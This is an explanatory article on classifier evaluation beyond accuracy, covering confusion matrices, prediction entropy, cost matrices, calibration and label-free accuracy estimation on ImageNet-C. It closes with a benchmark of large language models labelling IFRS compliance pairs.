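# Evaluating classifiers beyond accuracy: how predictions spread over classes and which classes are confused

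## What accuracy leaves out and the tools that show it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a scan as one of several diagnoses. Most modern classifiers first compute a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A decision step then picks an answer, usually the class with the highest probability. For one picture from a street camera, a model might output 0.40 for car, 0.35 for pedestrian, 0.20 for cyclist and 0.05 for truck, which makes the answer "car".

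Accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that match the true class on a labeled test set, and the error rate is one minus the accuracy. These two measures dominate the field. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which some 97% of reported performance results were error rates. But accuracy leaves out the probabilities behind the answers and which wrong class the model gave for each error.

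In an invented example, a test set holds 100 images each of pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks. Three classifiers, A, B and C, each label 340 of the 400 images correctly, so all three have an accuracy of 85% even though their errors differ. Classifier A confuses pedestrians only with cyclists and cars only with trucks, with 15 errors in each class. Classifier B also makes 15 errors in each class, but they are spread evenly, five to each wrong label. Classifier C labels every car correctly, but it also labels 25 pedestrians, 25 cyclists and 10 trucks as cars.

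### An old complaint about percent correct

Objections to judging predictions by accuracy alone date back to the 1880s. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. According to the pooled figures in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), 28 of his 2,803 forecasts correctly predicted a tornado and 2,680 correctly predicted none, so 96.6% were correct. Within two months of publication, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate.

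Finley also predicted 100 tornadoes when only 51 occurred. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists this ratio as the "bias score". It requires only the totals for each kind of forecast and event, and it shows the overprediction, which the 96.6% accuracy does not. Two other replies to Finley also anticipated later measures. The philosopher C. S. Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per prediction. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, quoted by Murphy, thought that for forecasts with three or more possible events, "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution of such a problem".

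A similar argument arose in machine learning a century later. In *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) tested standard algorithms on standard benchmark data and raised "serious concerns" about ranking them by accuracy. Hand and his co-authors add that, with two classes, the error rate depends only on the total number of errors, so it treats both kinds as equally serious. They contend that in most problems one kind is worse. They consider only two classes. With four classes there are twelve kinds of error, so the same error rate can result from many more combinations of errors.

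Labatut and Cherifi (2011), in *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, conclude that accuracy and the success rates of the individual classes are better suited to choosing a classifier than most other measures. They assume a single dataset with fixed class proportions, consider only final answers, and set aside any grouping of the classes. Accuracy is easy to interpret within those limits. The four-class example is consistent with this, but accuracy cannot distinguish between A, B and C.

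### The confusion matrix

The confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mistakes for which, information that accuracy leaves out. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) defines the entry in row i and column j as the number of examples of class i that the classifier labels as class j. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is the diagonal sum divided by the total number of examples. Some authors, including Labatut and Cherifi, swap the rows and columns, so readers have to check which convention a table uses.

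Each cell below holds one row of a classifier's confusion matrix. The four counts are the numbers of images labelled pedestrian, cyclist, car and truck, in that order.

| True class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 85, 15, 0, 0 | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 75, 0, 25, 0 |
| Cyclist | 15, 85, 0, 0 | 5, 85, 5, 5 | 0, 75, 25, 0 |
| Car | 0, 0, 85, 15 | 5, 5, 85, 5 | 0, 0, 100, 0 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 15, 85 | 5, 5, 5, 85 | 0, 0, 10, 90 |
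| All predictions | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 75, 75, 160, 90 |

Each row gives the recall for a class, which is the share of its true members that the classifier finds, and each column gives the precision, which is the share of the classifier's answers for that class that are right. C's recall for cars is 100%, which looks excellent, but its precision is 62.5% because 60 of its 160 "car" answers are wrong.

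*Prayatul Matrix* (2022) traces the confusion matrix to the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote of "contingency tables" in 1904, and its present name to psychology. An early use of the name is in a study of hearing, *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants* (Miller and Nicely, 1955). Five women took turns reading nonsense syllables over a noisy or filtered channel while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if they had to. The study used 16 consonants and collected 4,000 responses for each condition. In one of the noisier conditions, the listeners heard a spoken "p" as "p" 51 times, as "t" 53 times and as "k" 65 times.

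Earlier studies had mostly reported the percentage of words heard correctly, which treats all errors as equivalent. Miller and Nicely found that listeners' confusions fell into consistent patterns when noise or the loss of high frequencies degraded the speech, but scattered almost at random when the low frequencies were missing. A and B differ in roughly the same way.

Practitioners still use the table this way. For *Neo*, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2021) surveyed 20 people at Apple who work on classification. Fourteen gave model evaluation as their main reason for using confusion matrices, and seven used them to look for patterns in the errors, such as a class that the model predicts too often or a pair of classes that it confuses in only one direction. The survey also found that the counts on the diagonal can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the better a model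 gets, the harder its remaining confusions are to see. Size is also a problem, since a table for a thousand classes has a million cells. Researchers therefore look for summary numbers, but each one measures something different.

### Entropy, and three things "dispersion" can mean

Entropy is the usual measure of how evenly a set of counts spreads over its categories. If p is each category's share of the total, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum skips empty categories. Entropy is 0 when everything falls into one category and reaches its maximum of log₂ K when K categories have equal shares. For four classes, the maximum is 2 bits.

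For the bottom row of the table, this measure gives A and B the full 2 bits because they predict each class 100 times. C's predictions have shares of 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.40 and 0.225, which gives about 1.92 bits. The measure describes prediction dispersion, the spread of predictions over the available classes, which some papers call dispersity. C predicts "car" 60% too often but still scores close to 2 bits, so a value near the maximum is weak evidence that a classifier has no problems. A perfect classifier can also have a low value. If 70% of the test images showed cars and each other class made up 10%, it would score only 1.36 bits. The value therefore has to be compared with the spread of the true classes, much as the bias score compares forecasts with events.

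Entropy can also measure how widely the errors within one class spread, if the correct answers are left out of that class's row. In the pedestrian row, B's errors split 5/5/5, so their entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The entropy is 0 for A, which labels every misclassified pedestrian a cyclist, and for C, which labels every one a car. The other rows give the same values, except that C makes no errors on cars, so there is nothing to measure in that row. A therefore has the widest possible spread of predictions but the narrowest possible spread of errors within each class. Pooling the errors of all four classes before measuring raises A's entropy to 2 bits, because its errors cover the four labels evenly, but C's stays at 0, because all of its errors are labeled "car".

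"Dispersion" can also refer to the spread of a model's answers about one object. Suppose a camera follows a pedestrian for ten frames, and the model outputs "pedestrian" in five and "car" in the other five. The entropy of those answers is 1 bit. Ten different pedestrians, five labelled correctly and five labelled "car", would add the same counts to the confusion matrix, so this kind of spread can't be recovered from the matrix. Measuring it requires a record of the predictions for each object over time.

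Mutual information is a standard way to combine everything in the matrix into one measure. Hand and his co-authors describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about the true classes once the predictions are known. In the example, it is 1.39 bits for A, 1.15 for B and 1.40 for C. Higher is better, so C ranks first, slightly ahead of A.

Confusion entropy, a measure from 2010, gives the same order. *The Eigenvalues Entropy as a Classifier Evaluation Measure* (2025) describes it as the entropy of the misclassified observations. For each class, the measure expresses the errors that leave the class and those that enter it as shares of the sum of the class's row and column totals. It computes an entropy from those shares, then averages the entropies over the classes, giving more weight to classes with larger totals. The logarithm has base 2N − 2 for N classes, a convention that *A unifying view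 for performance measures in multi-class prediction* (2010) also uses. Confusion entropy is 0.22 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.19 for C, and lower is better.

Both measures give higher scores to errors that follow a rule, and C's errors follow a very simple one. Neither measure depends on what the classes are, so swapping the names "cyclist" and "truck" throughout leaves every value the same. Labatut and Cherifi describe an extreme case for measures of association in general, in which a classifier that mislabels every item, but always in the same way, gets the maximum score.

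### Groups and taxonomies

A and C differ once we consider what the classes mean. A driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist still recognizes a person on the road, but one that mistakes a pedestrian for a car does not. If we group the four classes into people and vehicles, A makes 0 cross-group errors out of 60, B makes 40 and C makes 50.

Miller and Nicely used a version of this calculation in 1955. They merged consonants into groups, counted any confusion within a group as correct, and reported the new score next to the original one. Scored this way, A rises from 85% to 100%, B to 90% and C to 87.5%. Miller and Nicely chose their groups so that confusions within a group were more likely than confusions between groups. For a safety question, the groups should instead be based on the consequences of an error, which may not match how similar the classes look or sound.

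A class taxonomy extends the idea from one level of groups to a whole tree. A common source is WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so two breeds of dog are closer together in the tree than a dog and a lorry. The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of a wrong prediction and the true class is the smallest branch that contains both. For pedestrian and cyclist this is "people", while for pedestrian and car it is the root of the tree. LCA distance expresses this as a number, for example 1 for an error within a group and 2 for an error between groups. Mistake severity is the average LCA distance over the wrong predictions only.

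These numbers depend on the judgements made in building the tree. Cyclists have wheels and use the carriageway, so someone might reasonably group them with the vehicles. With that change, A has 30 cross-group errors, B has 30 and C has 25. C now looks like the best of the three, even though it labels a quarter of all pedestrians as cars and its predictions haven't changed.

### What each mistake costs

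A cost matrix makes that judgement explicit. It has the same layout as the confusion matrix, but each cell holds a number for how bad it is to answer j when the truth is i. The total cost is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of the two tables. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, divides this total by the number of test samples and recommends the result, the expected cost, over the usual metrics. The error rate is the expected cost when every error costs 1 and every right answer costs 0, so reporting only accuracy amounts to choosing those costs, perhaps unintentionally.

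We again use people and vehicles as the two groups, and give each cross-group error a weight of 10 and any other error a weight of 1. The last row of the table below gives the weighted totals.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Entropy of predicted classes (bits) | 2 | 2 | 1.92 |
| Entropy of error destinations per true class (bits) | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Cross-group errors, out of 60 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
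| Total cost | 60 | 420 | 510 |

A and C have equally concentrated errors, but C's cost more than eight times as much. Concentration shows that the errors follow a pattern, but someone has to examine the pattern to tell whether it is good or bad.

The cost of 10 for a cross-group error is an assumption, but any cost above 1 gives the same ranking. If the cost is x, the totals are 60 for A, 40x + 20 for B and 50x + 10 for C. Other assumptions matter more. The matrix above assigns the same cost to a pedestrian labelled "car" as to a car labelled "pedestrian", although in traffic the latter may only cause some needless braking. If labelling a vehicle as a person costs 2 instead of 10, B's total falls from 420 to 260, while C's stays at 510 because all 50 of its cross-group errors are people labelled as vehicles. Ferrer recommends setting the costs together with experts in the task.

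In her account, expected cost also lets an evaluator compare a system with one that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. In the example, a system of that kind would cost 2,100 whichever class it chose, so A's cost is about 3% of that, B's 20% and C's 24%. The evaluator can also replace the class proportions of the test set with those the system will meet in use. If 70% of real images show cars and each of the other classes makes up 10%, C's accuracy rises to 94%, while A and B stay at 85%. Accuracy alone would then favour C, although its expected cost per image is still 0.51, against 0.15 for A.

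Total cost is also an incomplete summary. A total of 510 could come from 51 pedestrians labelled as cars or 510 labelled as cyclists, and an engineer would respond differently to each. Doolittle's remark about three or more events applies well here.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Costs also change which answer a model should give. In the earlier picture, the probabilities were 0.40 for car, 0.35 for pedestrian, 0.20 for cyclist and 0.05 for truck. If the model answers "car", there is a 0.55 chance that the object is a person, at a cost of 10, and a 0.05 chance that it is a truck, at a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 5.55. The same calculation for "pedestrian" gives 4.70, which makes it the better answer even though "car" is more probable. Choosing the most probable class minimises expected cost only if all errors cost the same. The calculation is only as reliable as the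 probabilities used in it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, predictions made with 99% certainty should be correct in 99 cases out of 100 (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009, *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*). In confidence calibration, the most common version in machine learning, a share p of the predictions whose highest class probability is p should be correct.

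The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the test predictions into bins by their top probability. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average top probability and the share of correct answers. Then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sorts nine predictions by confidence into five bins of equal width. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds two predictions, with an average confidence of 0.545 and one correct. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds four, with an average of 0.6875 and three correct. The top bin holds three, with an average of 0.867 and two correct. The gaps between average confidence and accuracy are 0.045, 0.0625 and 0.2, and their average, weighted by the number of predictions in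 each bin, is about 0.104. Most of that comes from a single prediction, in which the model labelled a dog as a toad with probability 0.92.

The ECE depends on the number of bins. With ten bins on the same scale, the ECE of the same nine predictions rises to about 0.18 (if 0.70 counts towards the lower of its two bins). Ferri and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that too few bins blur the real probabilities, while too many leave too little data in each bin to estimate them. Ferrer prefers to measure calibration with proper scoring rules, which score the stated probabilities directly against the actual class, so that the true probabilities get the best expected score.

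A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. Pavlovic gives the case of a model that always answers with the most common class and uses that class's real frequency as its confidence, which gives it an ECE of 0. For a subtler case, suppose A, B and C in the four-class example each attach a probability of 0.85 to every answer. All three are right 85% of the time, so all three have an ECE of 0. But C's "car" answers are right only 62.5% of the time, while its other three answers are always right. C's overconfidence on "car" and underconfidence on the other classes cancel out when ECE is calculated over all answers together.

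ECE ignores the probabilities below the top one. Suppose the values for pedestrian and truck in the street picture are swapped, giving 0.40 for car, 0.05 for pedestrian, 0.20 for cyclist and 0.35 for truck. The top answer and its confidence stay the same, so both lists count identically towards ECE. But the expected cost of answering "car" drops from 5.55 to 2.85, and "car" is now the right choice. A system that weighs costs therefore needs the whole list to be reliable. Full-vector calibration makes this precise by requiring that, among inputs with the same list of probabilities, the true classes occur in exactly those proportions.

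## Corrupted ImageNet images and the spread of predicted classes

The entropy of the predicted classes was the only measure in the four-class example that required no true labels. This makes it useful once a classifier is in use, when new images arrive unlabelled and may differ from the training images, which is called distribution shift. Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often a model is right on the new data from its predictions alone.

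Many earlier methods relied on confidence, assuming that accuracy has probably fallen if the top probabilities have. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) added prediction dispersion as a second clue. Its experiments mainly used ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes of contrast, to ImageNet's validation pictures. Each corruption comes in five strengths, which makes 95 test sets. The pictures keep their labels, so researchers can check any estimate against the true accuracy.

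Deng and colleagues counted how often each class was the top prediction of each of four models on each test set, then computed the entropy of the counts. The rank correlation between this entropy and accuracy was above 0.95. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.) Each model's predictions were concentrated in the fewest classes on the corruptions where its accuracy was lowest.

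### Why the answers bunch together

An image classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then assigns a class based on them. The features of clean pictures tend to form a separate cluster for each class. Corruption can remove the details that keep these clusters apart, so pictures from many classes end up with similar features and the model gives most of them the same few labels. In heavy fog, for example, pictures of dogs, lorries and teapots might all have features close to those of a class whose training photographs were pale.

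Deng and colleagues describe this bunching as a common pattern, citing earlier work on adapting models to new data, but their own evidence concerns the predictions rather than the clusters. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They plotted the features of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, under a contrast corruption. The clusters became less separate as the corruption got stronger.

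### Measuring the spread

The entropy of the top predictions does not reflect how certain the model was of each one. In a longer follow-up, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with what they call class entropy. They average the probability lists of all the pictures and take the entropy of that average. The two measures can differ sharply. If a model gives 0.6 to class 1 and 0.4 to class 2 for every picture, its top prediction is always class 1, so the entropy of the top predictions is 0. The entropy of the average list is 0.97 bits, close to the two-class maximum of 1.

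Class transport distance compares the distribution of top predictions with a reference, which in the 2025 article is an equal share for every class. Moving a prediction between any two classes counts the same, so the distance is the smallest share of predictions that would have to change to match the reference. A low distance means that the predictions are spread widely over the classes. In the four-class example, classifier C answered "car" 60 times too often in 400 pictures, so its distance is 0.15, while A and B have a distance of 0.

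The nuclear norm combines spread with confidence. Write the predictions as a matrix P with one row for each of n pictures and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend in independent directions. If all the rows are identical, only one singular value differs from zero. Deng and colleagues divide the sum by its largest possible value:

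normalised nuclear norm = (sum of singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

With two pictures and two classes, the divisor is √(2 × 2) = 2. If the classifier assigns the pictures to different classes with full confidence, both singular values are 1 and the score is 2/2 = 1. If it assigns both pictures to the same class with full confidence, the only nonzero singular value is √2 and the score falls to √2/2 ≈ 0.71. If it gives both pictures uniform probabilities, the only nonzero singular value is 1 and the score is 1/2 = 0.5. The table adds two intermediate cases.

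| Probabilities for picture 1 and picture 2 | Entropy of top predictions | Entropy of average probabilities | Class transport distance | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | depends on ties | 1 | depends on ties | 0.50 |

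Suppose that picture 1 shows class 1 and picture 2 shows class 2. The first row of the table is then a perfect result. If the model swaps the two labels, every answer is wrong, but the nuclear norm is still 1 and the other three measures don't change either, because none of the four uses the true labels. For the same reason, if A and B gave every answer with full certainty, their nuclear norm would be 1 at an accuracy of 85%, the same as for a perfect classifier. C's would be 0.99.

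The link between accuracy and the spread of predicted classes is an empirical regularity. It holds as long as whatever makes a model wrong also makes it less certain or narrows the range of classes it predicts.

### How well the estimates worked

For ImageNet, Deng and colleagues tested three vision transformers and three convolutional networks, two common designs for image classifiers. For each model, they plotted its score against its accuracy on the 95 corrupted sets and fitted a straight line. They could then use the line to estimate the model's accuracy on new data from its score. This method requires labels for the corrupted sets but not for the new data.

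R² measures the fit and is 1 when every point lies on the line. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.979 for the nuclear norm and 0.911 for mean confidence. The best competing method was average thresholded confidence (ATC), at 0.924. ATC uses labelled data from the original source to set a confidence threshold, then estimates accuracy as the share of new predictions above it. The rank correlations were closer, at 0.989 for the nuclear norm and 0.975 for mean confidence. Mean confidence therefore put the test sets in nearly the right order, and the nuclear norm mostly improved how closely the points followed a line.

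The gap was widest on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. For the ResNet-101 network, R² was 0.987 for the nuclear norm and 0.303 for mean confidence. This probably overstates the usual advantage, since mean confidence reached 0.836 for ResNet-50 on the same birds. The nuclear norm had the higher R² in both versions of the results, but the size of its advantage changed. The 2025 article raises the mean confidence figure for ResNet-101 from 0.303 to 0.533 and lowers the one for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C from 0.894 to 0.543. The nuclear norm figures are the same in both versions, at 0.987 for ResNet-101 and 0.967 for ConvNeXt.

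Artificial corruptions are a narrow test, so Deng and colleagues also used natural shifts. These included newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), sketches, artistic renditions, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. In the main results, all of these sets lie close to the line fitted on corrupted pictures, but in the appendix they describe ObjectNet as consistently off the line. They explain that models often misclassify ObjectNet pictures with high confidence, which keeps the nuclear norm high and is a milder version of the problem with swapped labels.

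In another check, Deng and colleagues made 200 test sets from CIFAR-10, each with three corruptions of random strength. They chose the three at random from ten that look unlike the corruptions used to fit the line. The results still fell around the line.

Deng and colleagues compared twelve measures in 2025. On the bird images, the nuclear norm had the highest average R², at 0.989. Class transport distance averaged 0.970 and class entropy only 0.641, so these two ways of measuring spread are not interchangeable. On corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account, such as fog that thickens with distance, ATC averaged 0.985, higher than the nuclear norm's 0.975.

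### Ranking different models

The 2025 article also tests how well these measures rank a pool of candidate models by accuracy on one unlabelled test set, which is closer to the problem a buyer faces. Across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and harder real-world datasets, the nuclear norm had the highest mean rank correlation, 0.883, compared with 0.760 for ATC and 0.656 for mean confidence. On the ImageNet sets alone, ATC was slightly ahead, at 0.942 to 0.935.

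An independent test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), produced much less encouraging results. Yu, Li and colleagues evaluated ten estimation methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They point out that some earlier papers reported correlations above 0.95 only for models of the same architecture, so they ranked models across architectures. The table compares their rank correlations with those of the 2025 article. ImageNet-A contains pictures selected because a strong model misclassified them, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

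| Test data | Nuclear norm, Deng and colleagues | Nuclear norm, Yu and colleagues | ATC, Deng and colleagues | ATC, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.939 | 0.260 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Sketches | 0.975 | 0.500 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| Renditions | 0.942 | 0.325 | 0.950 | 0.742 |
| ObjectNet | 0.952 | 0.674 | 0.962 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.135 | 0.828 | 0.503 |
| iWildCam | 0.876 | 0.103 | 0.835 | 0.669 |

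The nuclear norm loses more than ATC in every row. Even on ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues found that it scored only 0.596 at the strongest level of corruption, while ATC scored 0.933. On CivilComments, a set of online comments for models to classify as toxic or non-toxic, the nuclear norm scored −0.779, which means it ranked the models in nearly reverse order.

Yu and colleagues used 109 ImageNet models from one public library, while Deng and colleagues used a larger and more varied pool that included models trained on both pictures and text. For iWildCam, Deng and colleagues also used a different performance score, one that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. These differences may explain part of the gap. Still, a method whose ranking depends this much on the pool of models is risky for choosing a model. The evidence for the nuclear norm is much better when it is used to track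 a single model across different conditions.

### When the true classes are uneven

Every ImageNet-C test set has the same number of images from each of the 1,000 classes, so a good model should spread its predictions evenly, and a narrow spread means errors. Outside a benchmark, the true classes are rarely so balanced. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the prevalence of a disease changes with the season, public health measures, the population and clinical practice, so a diagnostic model that predicts influenza more often in January may be working correctly.

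In the earlier variant of the four-class example, where 70% of the pictures show cars, a perfect and fully certain classifier has a nuclear norm of 0.89 and a class transport distance of 0.45. On the balanced test set, C scored 0.99 and 0.15, so the perfect classifier looks worse than C on both measures.

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance in 2023 by removing images from some classes of ImageNet-C, so that class sizes decreased gradually from the most common to the rarest. The nuclear norm still gave good estimates when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as large as the most common. At 0.2 and below it did not, and ATC was more stable. The formula makes this plausible, since with many classes reduced in this way, a perfect classifier would score about 0.99 at a ratio of 0.4 and about 0.95 at 0.1. But many practical problems are much more imbalanced than a ratio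 of 0.1, and the dangerous class may be one case in a thousand.

The differences between the measures were clearer in the 2025 follow-up. Mean confidence remained closely tied to accuracy at every level of imbalance, while class entropy and class transport distance, which measure only spread, did poorly throughout. The nuclear norm and other combined measures fell in between and became unreliable below a ratio of 0.4. In the ranking task, class entropy had a correlation of −0.554 on ImageNet-A and −0.415 on iWildCam, so models with wider spread tended to perform worse.

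As an extreme case, Yu and colleagues included three test sets that each contain a single subgroup that models often get wrong, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of faces. The CelebA task is to say whether the person is blond, so a perfect model would answer "blond" for every image in this test set. Confidence optimal transport, one of the methods in the benchmark, resembles class transport distance but uses the full probability lists. Its reference is the class mix of the original validation data. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.922 on CelebA, −0.960 on a set of waterbirds photographed on land, and −0.786 on chest X-rays of ill women.

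Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence about certain subgroups causes the failures on these sets. For the transport measure, the make-up of the test set would be enough to explain them. Once a model answers "blond" more often than the validation mix predicts, each further correct "blond" answer moves its predictions away from the reference and lowers its estimated accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states the method's assumption that the new data has about the same class mix as the source data.

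### Correcting for the class mix

The obvious fix is to compare the predictions with the true class mix instead of an even one. Deng and colleagues tried a simple version in the appendix to their 2023 paper. They kept the nuclear norm but replaced the number of classes in its divisor with a smaller number, 1,000 − 80 × (1 − r), where r is the estimated size of the rarest classes relative to the most common. At r = 0.1 this gives 928 classes and raises every score by nearly 4%, so a perfect classifier's score would rise from 0.95 to about 0.99. The correction improved the estimates on imbalanced sets, but they chose the constant 80 by experiment and present the result as a starting point.

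Without labels, the class mix is unknown, and counting the predicted classes is not enough to find it because those counts include the model's errors. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) cites a 2008 proof by Forman that such counts are biased whenever the class mix differs from that of the training data. The standard correction uses a confusion matrix from labelled source data. Suppose this matrix shows that a model labels 90% of pedestrians and 10% of vehicles as "pedestrian". If the model labels 26% of the new pictures as "pedestrian", pedestrians must make up 20% of them, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

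This works only if the model's error rates within each class stay the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states the assumption that classes may become more or less common, but the appearance of each class must not change. Fog and blur change that appearance. If fog cuts the share of pedestrians the model recognises to 50%, the same 26% of answers implies that pedestrians make up 40% of the pictures, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 is also 0.26. The same counts can therefore result from a change in the class mix or a change in the errors. An accuracy estimate has to distinguish the two, so the repair needs outside knowledge of at least one.

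Expectation-maximisation is an alternative to the confusion matrix that repeatedly adjusts the assumed class mix until it best fits the model's probabilities on the new data. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, it did better than the confusion-matrix approach in earlier comparisons when researchers first calibrated the probabilities. But *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* cites a 2021 stress test by Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, who found the method reliable only with few classes and a calibrated classifier. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift.

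Some recent work uses confidence instead, which avoids assuming an even spread. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, so that a common class does not dominate the correction. Its tool, MOVAL, estimates performance both overall and for each class, on natural and medical images. For safety questions, these per-class estimates are more useful than a single accuracy figure.

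Another approach ranks the candidate models without estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for six chest X-ray models moved between hospitals, and reports rank correlations of up to 0.943. In a ranking of six models, that value means that only two adjacent models are in the wrong order. The paper describes performance estimation on unlabelled data as an open problem.

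### Spread among the features

Xie and colleagues measure dispersion one step earlier, in the features. They group the images by predicted class and take the squared distance from each group's centre to the centre of all the images. They weight each squared distance by the size of its group, add the results, divide by the number of classes minus one, and take the logarithm. A high score means the predicted groups lie far apart, whether or not the predictions are spread evenly over the classes.

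On corrupted versions of TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score reached an average R² of 0.970, against 0.847 for the best of the other methods that need no further training. How tightly each group held together was largely unrelated to accuracy. On CIFAR-10 test sets with severe class imbalance, the score's average R² was 0.953. Without the weights, R² for one of the networks on these sets fell from 0.968 to 0.748. However, this experiment used the score to predict the accuracy the model would have on balanced data, not the accuracy a user would see on the imbalanced images.

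The score failed on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Xie and colleagues fitted a line on ordinary corruptions of CIFAR-10 and used it to predict the error on adversarial images. The predictions had a mean squared error of 1.359, compared with 0.847 to 0.933 for four other methods. When the researchers grouped the images by true class instead of predicted class, the mean squared error fell to 0.483.

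Their plots of the features show why the score rose as the accuracy fell. Ordinary corruption pushes the clusters together, but the attack moved images into the wrong clusters and pushed those clusters further apart. An attack that produced confident errors spread over many classes would probably mislead the nuclear norm in the same way.

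## Language models as classifiers that favour one label

The ImageNet models gave fewer different answers as the pictures got worse, but a large language model can favour one answer even when the text is clear. People use these models as classifiers by giving them a text and a list of permitted answers, usually without training them on the task. Label bias is a tendency to give certain answers regardless of the input.

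### The IFRS benchmark

International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are accounting rules for companies, and auditors check financial statements against them requirement by requirement. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, built a benchmark for one step of this work. Each item pairs a paragraph of the standards with a paragraph from a company's financial statements, and the classifier chooses one of three labels:

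- "Complied" means that the requirement concerns the paragraph's topic and the paragraph satisfies it.
- "Not complied" means that the requirement concerns the topic but this paragraph alone does not satisfy it. Another passage in the same report still might.
- "Not applicable" means that the requirement concerns something else, such as a rule on leases set against a paragraph on revenue.

The researchers drew 4,000 paragraphs at random from the statements of 329 companies, mostly small or mid-sized Canadian firms. A text-similarity model matched each paragraph with five requirements, giving 20,000 pairs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, then labelled every pair and gave a confidence for each label.

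The three models agreed on 11,161 pairs, and their shared answer became the reference label without a human check. The other 8,839 pairs went to three junior IFRS analysts, who could not see the models' answers. Most of these pairs had only one analyst. On 161 pairs that all three labelled, any two analysts agreed 65.8% of the time on average. Two senior specialists reviewed the split and difficult cases and left two pairs unresolved, so 8,837 pairs have human labels. Of these, 73.9% are "not applicable", 15.8% "not complied" and 10.3% "complied".

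### What the confusion matrices show

Akasukpe and colleagues computed a confusion matrix for each model on all 20,000 pairs, using the majority vote of the three models as the true class. Each cell below gives the percentages of pairs that a model labelled "not complied", "not applicable" and "complied", in that order.

| Majority label | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
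| Not complied | 99.0, 0.2, 0.8 | 89.7, 9.2, 1.1 | 70.3, 25.0, 4.7 |
| Not applicable | 47.2, 52.7, 0.1 | 0.5, 99.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 99.6, 0.2 |
| Complied | 14.7, 1.6, 83.7 | 11.4, 0.2, 88.4 | 6.0, 1.6, 92.5 |

GPT-4.1 labelled almost half of the "not applicable" pairs "not complied", while Gemini mostly made the opposite error, labelling "not complied" pairs "not applicable". But these errors are measured against the majority vote of the three models, so when two models share a mistake, the third model's correct answer counts as an error. The models do worse when measured against the human labels.

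| On the 8,837 human-labelled pairs | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.3% | 67.2% | 73.7% |
| Recall for "not complied" | 98% | 27% | 13% |
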